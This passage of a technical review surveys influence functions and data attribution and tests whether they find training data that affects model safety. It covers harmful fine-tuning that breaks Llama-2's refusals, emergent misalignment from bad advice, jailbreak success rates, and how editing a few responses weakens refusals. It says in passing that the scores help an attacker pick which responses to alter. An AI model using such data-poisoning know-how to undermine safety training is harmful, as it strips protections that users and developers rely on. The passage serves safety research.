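Results on larger networks were mixed. On handwritten digits, with weight decay, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 for the much larger ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. For a test image with median loss, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.19. Weight decay did not reliably raise the correlation, which for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10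 was 0.42 with it and 0.69 without it.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining was a poor standard of comparison. Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes after each deletion. When they did the same without deleting anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. The extra training alone could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph, and they acknowledged that their ground truth was noisy.

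Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They also questioned two parts of the test.

- Retraining from the finished weights assumes that the model stays near its original minimum. On Iris the test loss settled smoothly after a deletion, but on handwritten digits it jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left that minimum.
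- Rank correlation can hide large errors. In two of their experiments it was about 0.85, yet the estimated changes in loss followed the true ones closely in one experiment and differed greatly from them in the other.

The reply weakens the claims about width and depth but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer on Iris, so their experiment was a weak test of whether depth harms estimates for a whole network. They too found poor correlations for the larger image networks. They conclude that, because the validation method is flawed, there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate, but a flawed method can't show that they are accurate either.

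### The question that influence functions answer

A year before that reply, Bae, Ng and colleagues gave a more useful diagnosis in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They divided the gap between retraining and an influence estimate into five parts by changing one thing at a time.

1. *Warm start.* Retrain from the finished weights instead of the original starting weights.
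2. *Proximity.* Add a penalty for moving away from the finished weights, which is what damping amounts to.
3. *Non-convergence.* Replace the training loss with one that the finished model already minimises, since real training usually stops early.
4. *Linearisation.* Follow the tangent instead of solving the resulting problem exactly.
5. *Solver error.* Approximate the product with the inverse Hessian instead of computing it exactly.

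After the third change, the problem is the one that defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $w_s$ for the finished weights, $f(w, x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and $\lambda_{\text{damp}}$ for the damping. For the removal of $z_i$, the PBRF is the $w$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(w, x_j),\, f(w_s, x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(w, z_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{damp}}}{2}\,\lVert w - w_s\rVert^2.$$

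$D_j$ is the *Bregman divergence* of the loss, which is how far the loss at the new output lies above its tangent at the old output. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The second term makes the model fit $z_i$ worse, and the third keeps the weights close to where they were.

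The 100-label model illustrates the third change. Suppose we stop training early, when the model's number is 0.90 instead of 0.99. If we then delete the 0 and train to the end, the number rises to 1.00, but 0.09 of that 0.10 rise would have happened without the deletion. With half the squared error as the loss and no damping, the PBRF moves only from 0.900 to 0.909. That change of 0.009 is much closer to the deletion's true effect of 0.01.

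For each network, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, one at a time. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference between the influence estimates and retraining in image classifiers, regression networks and a two-layer language model. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. On handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss therefore matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining.

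| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from the start | With retraining from the finished weights | With the PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so every value in the first column is consistent with no relationship. Training noise may be partly responsible, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue about such tests, but it does not fully explain the GPT-2 results, where the EK-FAC score stays near 0.48 after correction. Part of that gap may come from the size of the deletion, because the LDS test removed half of the examples, and Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as more are removed.

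Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and are not inherently fragile. That quantity is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but alignment fragility is about what happens when the training data change.

### Finding harmful examples in a fine-tuning set

The three papers discussed so far mostly studied image classifiers and other small networks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on a safety problem. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With 230 harmless examples in the mix, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. Fine-tuning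 on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

The next test was whether each method, given a harmful answer, ranked one of the harmful training examples first. RepSim, a simpler method, compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, half the examples harmful | Llama-2-7B, 8% harmful | Mistral-7B, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
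| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

LiSSA and DataInf are two ways to approximate the inverse Hessian. When 8% of the examples were harmful, two of the influence methods picked a harmful example on Llama-2-7B far less often than the 8% expected by chance. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper highest. Both texts are numbered lists, so the score may reflect the format more than the subject.

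These results count against using influence scores to find harmful data, but they don't show whether the scores match retraining, because Li, Zhao and colleagues did not delete the top-ranked examples in this experiment and retrain. If the 20 harmful examples are interchangeable, a correct score for each would be low. The recycling example may actually have made that answer more likely. In a separate test on sorting sentences by emotion or grammatical task, the researchers did fine-tune models on the examples each method selected, and the models trained on RepSim's selections did better.

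They propose three causes for the failures, one of which is approximation error. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, so with damping its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the curvature correction has almost no effect. This would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian performed so similarly. But low rank isn't enough for the argument. With the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the gradients of the training examples lie entirely in the directions that have curvature, and in those directions the inverse is close to that multiple of the identity only if the damping is much larger than the curvature.

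The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence, since the accuracy of the influence methods varied erratically between checkpoints during fine-tuning. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding about non-convergence. The third, which Li, Zhao and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in a model's weights don't track changes in its behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama-2-7B the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke its refusals. This is a good argument against measuring fragility by the distance the weights move, but a weaker one against influence functions, because multiplying by $\nabla m$ accounts for the direction of the movement as well as its length.

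In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (November 2026) addressed the missing retraining step. They pretrained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that had a certain property. The property could be a grammatical pattern, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. If a model learned the property only when those sentences were present, those sentences had taught it. The researchers could then check whether the influence methods ranked them highly.

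The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not have the property. The number that had it, and the way the others were relevant, varied with the property, model size and method. The experiment removes whole groups of sentences, so it can confirm that a group mattered but not that any one sentence's score is correct.

### Differentiating through the training run

The first three parts of the mismatch arise because the usual formula treats the finished model as the solution of a minimisation problem. *Unrolling* avoids this by differentiating through the long sequence of small updates that make up training. Earlier versions of unrolling approximated the result, but MAGIC computes it exactly.

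Let $v$ be a list of data weights, one for each training example, all equal to 1 in the original run. Setting $v_i = 0$ removes $z_i$. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, which includes the model's weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each update is a function $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, v)$. The data weights affect the final model through every step that uses the corresponding examples, so by the chain rule

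$$\frac{dm}{dv} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial v}.$$

The first factor is the effect of one update on the final measurement, after all later training. The second is the direct effect of the data weights on that update. An algorithm called REPLAY computes the sum backwards.

1. Run the training and save some of the states along the way.
2. Compute the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state.
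3. Go back one step. Reload that state and its batch of examples, work out how each example's weight affected the update, multiply by the current gradient, and add the result to that example's total.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, and return to step 3 until reaching the start of training.

The totals are then the exact influence of every training example on that measurement. Storing every state would take too much memory, so REPLAY keeps only around $\log T$ of them at a time and recomputes the rest as needed.

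We can work through the 100-label model by hand again. The number starts at 0 and takes three gradient steps of size 0.5 on half the squared error, averaged over the 100 labels. Each step moves it halfway to 0.99, to 0.495, 0.7425 and then 0.866. Training is far from finished, so the formula with the inverse Hessian doesn't apply. One unit of weight on the single 0 label lowers the number at each step by 0.005 times its current value, and every later step halves that reduction.

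| Step | Number before the step | Direct effect of the weight on the 0 | Share left at the end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7425 | −0.00371 | 1 | −0.00371 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.00248 | 0.5 | −0.00124 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The total is −0.00495, so deleting the 0 should raise the final number by 0.00495. Retraining for three steps with its weight set to zero raises it by 0.00496. Adding up the direct effects without the halving, as TracIn does, would give 0.0062, about a quarter too high.

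Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with everything else unchanged. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 270,000 instruction examples, and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were the right size as well as in the right order.

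### What the near-perfect scores depend on

Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights, data order and every other random choice, so MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have turned out with different data. This makes the noise-to-signal ratio zero, which is why a test with 1% deletions can produce a correlation of 0.96. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict the average over many runs. A developer who wants the average effect can average MAGIC's scores over seeds, but each seed requires its own replay.

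Training must also respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, and many standard training routines don't. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom had to add a small constant inside Adam's square root to stop the gradients from blowing up. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though the method then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. This omission is less of a problem for safety training, which starts from a pretrained model.

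The tests removed examples at random, but a safety team would want to know about the worst ones. A random 1% of the Gemma data is about 2,700 examples, and many of their positive and negative effects cancel out. The 2,700 examples with the highest scores almost all have effects in the same direction, so removing them moves the model much further from the original run, where the tangent is less accurate. The method also tends to overestimate the effects of the examples it scores highest. Accuracy can decline with larger deletions even when they are random. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5%.

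Finally, the measurement in every test was a loss, so predicting a refusal rate would also require a good behavioural proxy.

### Many requests at once

In practice, a replay takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This is little computation for a single query. Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one GPU for a CIFAR-10 image, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those two methods take barely longer for a thousand queries than for one, whereas MAGIC needs a separate replay for each. Studying 520 harmful requests one by one would take as much computation as training the model 1,560 to 2,600 times.

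The average log-probability of refusal over all 520 requests is a single measurement, so it needs only one replay. The result would show which training examples raise or lower that average, but not whether an example protects against a particular kind of request, or makes refusal more likely for some requests and less likely for others.

Chen and colleagues' September 2026 method aims to recover separate scores for many queries from fewer replays. The scores form a table with one row per query and one column per training example. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can return any weighted mix of the rows. After each replay, the method makes a forward pass through training to measure how similar every row is to the mix from that replay. It then estimates each row as the closest combination of the mixes collected so far.

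Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the mixes. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error of the table, and SPELL to maximize the average LDS. They tested both methods on ResNet-9 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories. The LDS values are for 500 queries with 1% of the training data removed.

| Method | Replays | ResNet-9 | Language model |
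|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixes | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of replays by four-fifths lowers the LDS by about half. MAGIC's near-perfect score on the language model also comes from an easy case, because fine-tuning lasted only 256 steps at a low learning rate and each query was the loss on a single next token.

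SPELL has the higher average LDS, but MAGE may be the better measure of fragility for an auditor looking for requests on which a few training examples matter a lot. The average counts all queries equally, including those whose loss barely changes no matter which examples are deleted. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the quarter with the largest influence scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared influence. With 500 replays, MAGE matched MAGIC's LDS of 0.92 on that quarter but reached only 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest scores, while SPELL's LDS was 0.76 and 0.59, respectively.

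The auditor could also tell in advance which requests those are likely to be. The length of a query's gradient on the finished model can be computed without a replay, and its rank correlation with the query's total influence was 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on the stories.

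## What happens when high-scoring safety data is removed or rewritten

Most of the retraining tests so far deleted random examples and measured loss on some text. A developer would instead use influence scores to rank the training examples by their effect on a harmful behaviour, remove or rewrite the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and count its harmful answers. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Their scores often identified groups of examples that affected the behaviour, but none of the teams measured the effect of a single example.

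Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment because researchers already know which examples are bad. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models fine-tuned on insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later researchers produced it with incorrect medical advice and other bad data, while harmless versions of the same data had no comparable effect.

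### Recognising data already known to be bad

The easiest way to test a score is to check whether it separates examples already labelled bad from those labelled good. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers that follow from training on it. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion, each already fine-tuned on insecure code. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

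The AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so chance is 0.5. After the models were trained on insecure code, it rose from 0.552 to 0.604 for Qwen and from 0.431 to 0.865 for Mistral. The link between an example's score and whether it was insecure was therefore weak or absent before that training, which makes the score more useful for investigating a misaligned model than for screening data in advance.

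The rise may have another explanation. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and that alone could make the gradients of the two sets differ. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help rule this out.

The signal also transferred poorly between models. When the fine-tuned Mistral scored the code against Qwen's harmful answers, the AUC fell only to 0.832. When the fine-tuned Qwen scored it against Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247, so the secure example scored higher in about three out of four pairs.

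Long harmful answers cause a separate difficulty because most of their tokens are ordinary. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe examples among about 41,700 others. Their method, DABUF, uses gradient similarity and worked poorly when the query was a model's own long harmful answer. They therefore had a safety classifier flag fewer than 200 candidates, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed ones as the query. With this change, DABUF beat existing safety classifiers by up to 7.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and retraining on the filtered data gave safer models. The safety test had only 30 prompts, so one answer changes the attack success rate by 3.3 points. Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-Guide* (2025) that standard influence functions missed harmful training records, and scored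 individual tokens instead.

A method can be good at recognising bad examples without finding the ones that do the most damage. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They ranked all 12,000 with several methods, removed the top half and retrained.

| Ranking method | Bad examples removed (of 6,000) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
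|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but left about twice as much misalignment. EK-FAC's result is barely distinguishable from that of random removal. The two rates differ by 1.8 points, and because each comes from 800 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points before allowing for training noise.

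Paulo and colleagues found the opposite pattern with an even mixture of good and bad career advice. WildGuard, a safety classifier, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard score. In both experiments, the number of bad examples a method caught poorly predicted the effect of removing the examples it selected.

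### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Outside such experiments, nobody knows which examples are bad, so researchers have to test a filter by retraining the model. Reddy and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on Tulu 3. To score 939,343 examples quickly enough, they simplified LoRIF into a method called SimpleLoRIF. It computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers and leaves out the curvature correction, so the score is a plain gradient similarity. They argue that this is enough to rank examples, but the score no longer estimates a leave-one-out effect. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs.

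They used 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, as the query. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to these answers, trained four models on the remainder, called SafeTulu, and attacked the models with GCG. They repeated this with three other ways of choosing the 20%: at random, by an LLM judge's safety score, and by an earlier gradient method from He and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

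| Model | Nothing removed | Random | LLM judge | He and colleagues | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The headline fall of up to 22% is a relative figure for Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The 8B model had a larger relative fall of 40%, but that is only 4.7 points, and random removal accounts for 2 of them. Success rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

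All the scores came from a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filter also worked on Llama and Olmo. Transfer between models was poor in the insecure-code experiment. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link from code to unrelated harmful answers is more indirect, so it depends more on the model.

The comparison with random removal is convincing, but the comparison with the LLM judge is less so. The judge gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. Filtering by these scores removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including mathematics, code and tables. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the examples in those parts had the same harmless score, so the examples removed from them were chosen at random. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of the dataset, and nearly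 three-quarters of what was removed was random.

Results for smaller removals fit this explanation. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Share removed | LLM judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

At 5% and 10%, SimpleLoRIF is ahead by 1.3 points, which is about the size of the standard errors. It is clearly better only at 20% and 40%, where the judge has little information left to use.

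When 40% of the data is removed, SimpleLoRIF no longer has an advantage over unfiltered training. Either the examples ranked between 20% and 40% helped on balance to keep the model safe, or losing so much data hurt the model.

SimpleLoRIF also removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which contain much of Tulu 3's safety data. One removed example is a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. A refusal can resemble a harmful answer because both are about the same subject, so some of the removed examples were probably making the model safer. The attack success rate still fell because it depends on the combined effect of all the removed examples.

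Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter removed. In one mathematics subset, removed examples contained Python error messages 1.7 times as often as the examples it kept. In another, the filter tended to remove word problems solved with simple arithmetic and keep those solved with algebra. They wonder whether direct answers teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that these are only correlations. Removing only the examples with error messages and retraining would test whether the first correlation is causal.

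### Asking about a concept instead of an answer

An ordinary influence query is the log-probability of a particular answer, so it gives credit to training examples that merely share words with that answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". If $a(x; w)$ is the activation at some layer for a test input $x$, the measurement becomes

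$$m(w) = v^\top a(x; w),$$

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

In one example, a fine-tuned model recommends buying a weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

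Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset consisted of bad examples, which were objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty math solutions. In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top 10% to 20% often produced a more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, the full dataset led to an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while the selected subset led to a score about ten times as high.

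Replacing parts of the formula with the identity matrix gives two faster scores. *Projection difference* measures how much further the training answer points along $v$ than the answer the model would have given by itself. The *vector filter* measures only how far the training answer points along $v$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The faster scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

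On real data, the vector filter, which required the least compute, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and an instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The gain in safety is small in absolute terms because the full dataset did little harm.

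### Filtering and swapping preference pairs

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, concerns a harmful behaviour that nobody planted and a dataset with two responses to each request, where the earlier examples had one. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

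Goodfire looked for the cause with a probe rather than an influence function. For 150 requests that showed the problem, the researchers subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new one and averaged the differences. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses matched this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, repeated the DPO training, and tested the resulting model on 120 real requests of the same form.

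- Removing the pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected responses reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.

At this size, the probe did better than random removal, an LLM judge and a version of the gradient method LESS, but the judge and LESS did better for the smallest removal tested. In a separate experiment, leaving out all pairs involving any of four language models that had helped write the data reduced harmful responses by 84%.

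The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$, explains why swapping is stronger than deleting. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $u$ measures how much training has moved the model towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. At the start of training $u = 0$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $-1/2$. Swapping the responses changes the sign of $u$, so the derivative becomes $+1/2$. Deleting a pair changes its weight from 1 to 0, while swapping it initially has the same effect as changing its weight from 1 to $-1$. If effects were proportional to weight, swapping would do twice as much as deleting, but that is impossible here because twice 63% is more than 100%.

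### Which bad advice matters, and to which models

In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues asked whether some examples do more damage than others when every example in a dataset is bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to 44 test questions from under 5% to about 45%. They trained 12 models on each version of the data, combining four initialisations with three data orders.

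Their query also solves part of the problem with behavioural proxies. Instead of writing out fixed answers, they sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and had a judge score each one. They weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its score minus the average for that question. This rests on an identity from reinforcement learning,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(y) - \bar{s})\,\nabla \log p_w(y \mid x)\big],$$

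where $s(y)$ is the judge's score for the answer $y$ and $\bar{s}$ is its mean. The weighted gradient approximates the derivative of the expected score itself, so it does not depend on a particular wording.

Removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Filtering by WildGuard's harmfulness scores had much less effect. Removing the advice it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the advice it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

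Paulo and colleagues also split the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate set of models on each tenth. The misalignment rate mostly fell with each step down the ranking, from about 20 points above the random baseline for the top tenth to about 20 points below it for the bottom tenth.

One number can't describe an example's effect in every dataset, because its leave-one-out effect can change sign from one dataset to another. Removing the lowest-scoring examples from the full dataset made the model more misaligned, which suggests that they were reducing misalignment. But a model trained only on the bottom 5% was misaligned about 20% of the time, far more often than the original model. An average of labels behaves the same way. If most labels average 0.5 and a few are 0.2, deleting those few raises the mean, but training on them alone raises a model's prediction from 0 to 0.2.

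Nobody yet knows why some examples of bad advice are more influential than others. An example's length and training loss predicted little about its influence. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting data for those qualities was less effective than selecting by influence. Some examples may be more influential partly because they more strongly teach the narrow task of giving bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

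Influence scores for the same examples only partly matched across models. Scores from two runs of the same model that differed only in seed had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the rank correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from models in the same family did not match more consistently than scores from models in different families. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the misalignment rate usually moved in the predicted direction, but by less than with OLMo's own scores.

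A training example's fragility score is therefore specific to a model. A developer could use a small model to screen data for a larger one, as Reddy and colleagues did, but shouldn't expect the same examples to be the most dangerous in both.

### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

In the main part of their study, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 ordinary examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, a probe, activations or an LLM judge, then retrained the model.

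For most of the behaviours, no method did reliably better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee think that the model had already learned them as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring them out. If so, the true leave-one-out effect of every example would be close to zero, and a filter would have no influential examples to remove.

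Refusal was the exception. It did not increase after training on code alone, filtering reduced it, and adding the removed kind of example to the coding data restored it. This suggests that refusals depend on a narrower set of examples than most assistant habits do, which should make their fragility easier to measure but also makes them vulnerable to the removal of those examples. The probe and the LLM judge, not EK-FAC, were the best methods for refusal.

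### Deleting an example or rewriting its answer

Luo and colleagues compared the effects of deleting fine-tuning examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses while keeping the instructions. To choose the examples, they computed EK-FAC influence on abstention for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 2.5% of the data with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest. They used the same data order for all runs of a model, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

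Deleting the high-scoring examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. At other weights, abstention didn't change steadily with the weight either. Rewriting the responses as abstentions consistently increased abstention, and rewriting them as direct answers decreased it. Both effects were substantially larger than those of rewriting random examples.

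Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. The next table shows results on two sets of harmful requests, where higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete | Predicted to support refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Delete | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 |
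| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to support refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.831 | 0.838 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Predicted to support refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Predicted to weaken refusal | 0.471 | 0.584 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 |

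Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal gave exactly the same two scores as deleting those that supposedly weakened it. If the influence scores had been right and the effects large enough to see, the first deletion would have made the model less safe and the second would have made it safer.

Rewriting examples had much larger effects than removing them. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to show compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting those with the highest influence. Selecting examples by influence helped more on HarmBench, and it also helped when the new responses were refusals.

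The safer models did worse on XSTest, a test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the examples with the highest influence were rewritten as refusals, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. But the score also fell to 0.252 when the same examples were rewritten to show compliance, which shouldn't make a model refuse more often, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation.

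The weak effects of deletion don't necessarily conflict with the results from Tulu 3, because the deletions were of very different sizes. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 5% of Tulu 3, the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 3 points, with a standard error of about 2, so an effect from half as much data would be easy to miss. Redundancy probably matters too. In the 100-label model, deleting one of the 1s also moved the mean far less than rewriting it as a 0.

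Influence scores may thus be useful for deciding where to edit a dataset even when they fail to predict the effect of deletion. This helps both a developer who wants to strengthen refusals and an attacker who can alter a few responses. The scores still don't measure fragility, because their size doesn't predict how much the model will change.

### From a group of examples to one

Some of this work does predict the size of a change, but for a whole dataset. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) predicts before training which behaviours DPO will strengthen or suppress. Its predictions explained about 90% of the variance across behaviours in what models learned from a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. It also traced a loss of safety to clusters of pairs in which a fictional setting excuses a harmful request. Goodfire sells a product based on this method, so independent tests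 would be valuable. Even if those tests confirm the result, a method that makes accurate predictions for a dataset may not do so for each pair in it.

Removing the top-ranked fifth of a dataset tests whether those examples matter more as a group than the same number of random ones, so it can't test predictions for single examples either. A ranking can pass despite many individual mistakes, as SimpleLoRIF did even though it removed refusals. Like the LDS, the test ignores the scale of the scores.

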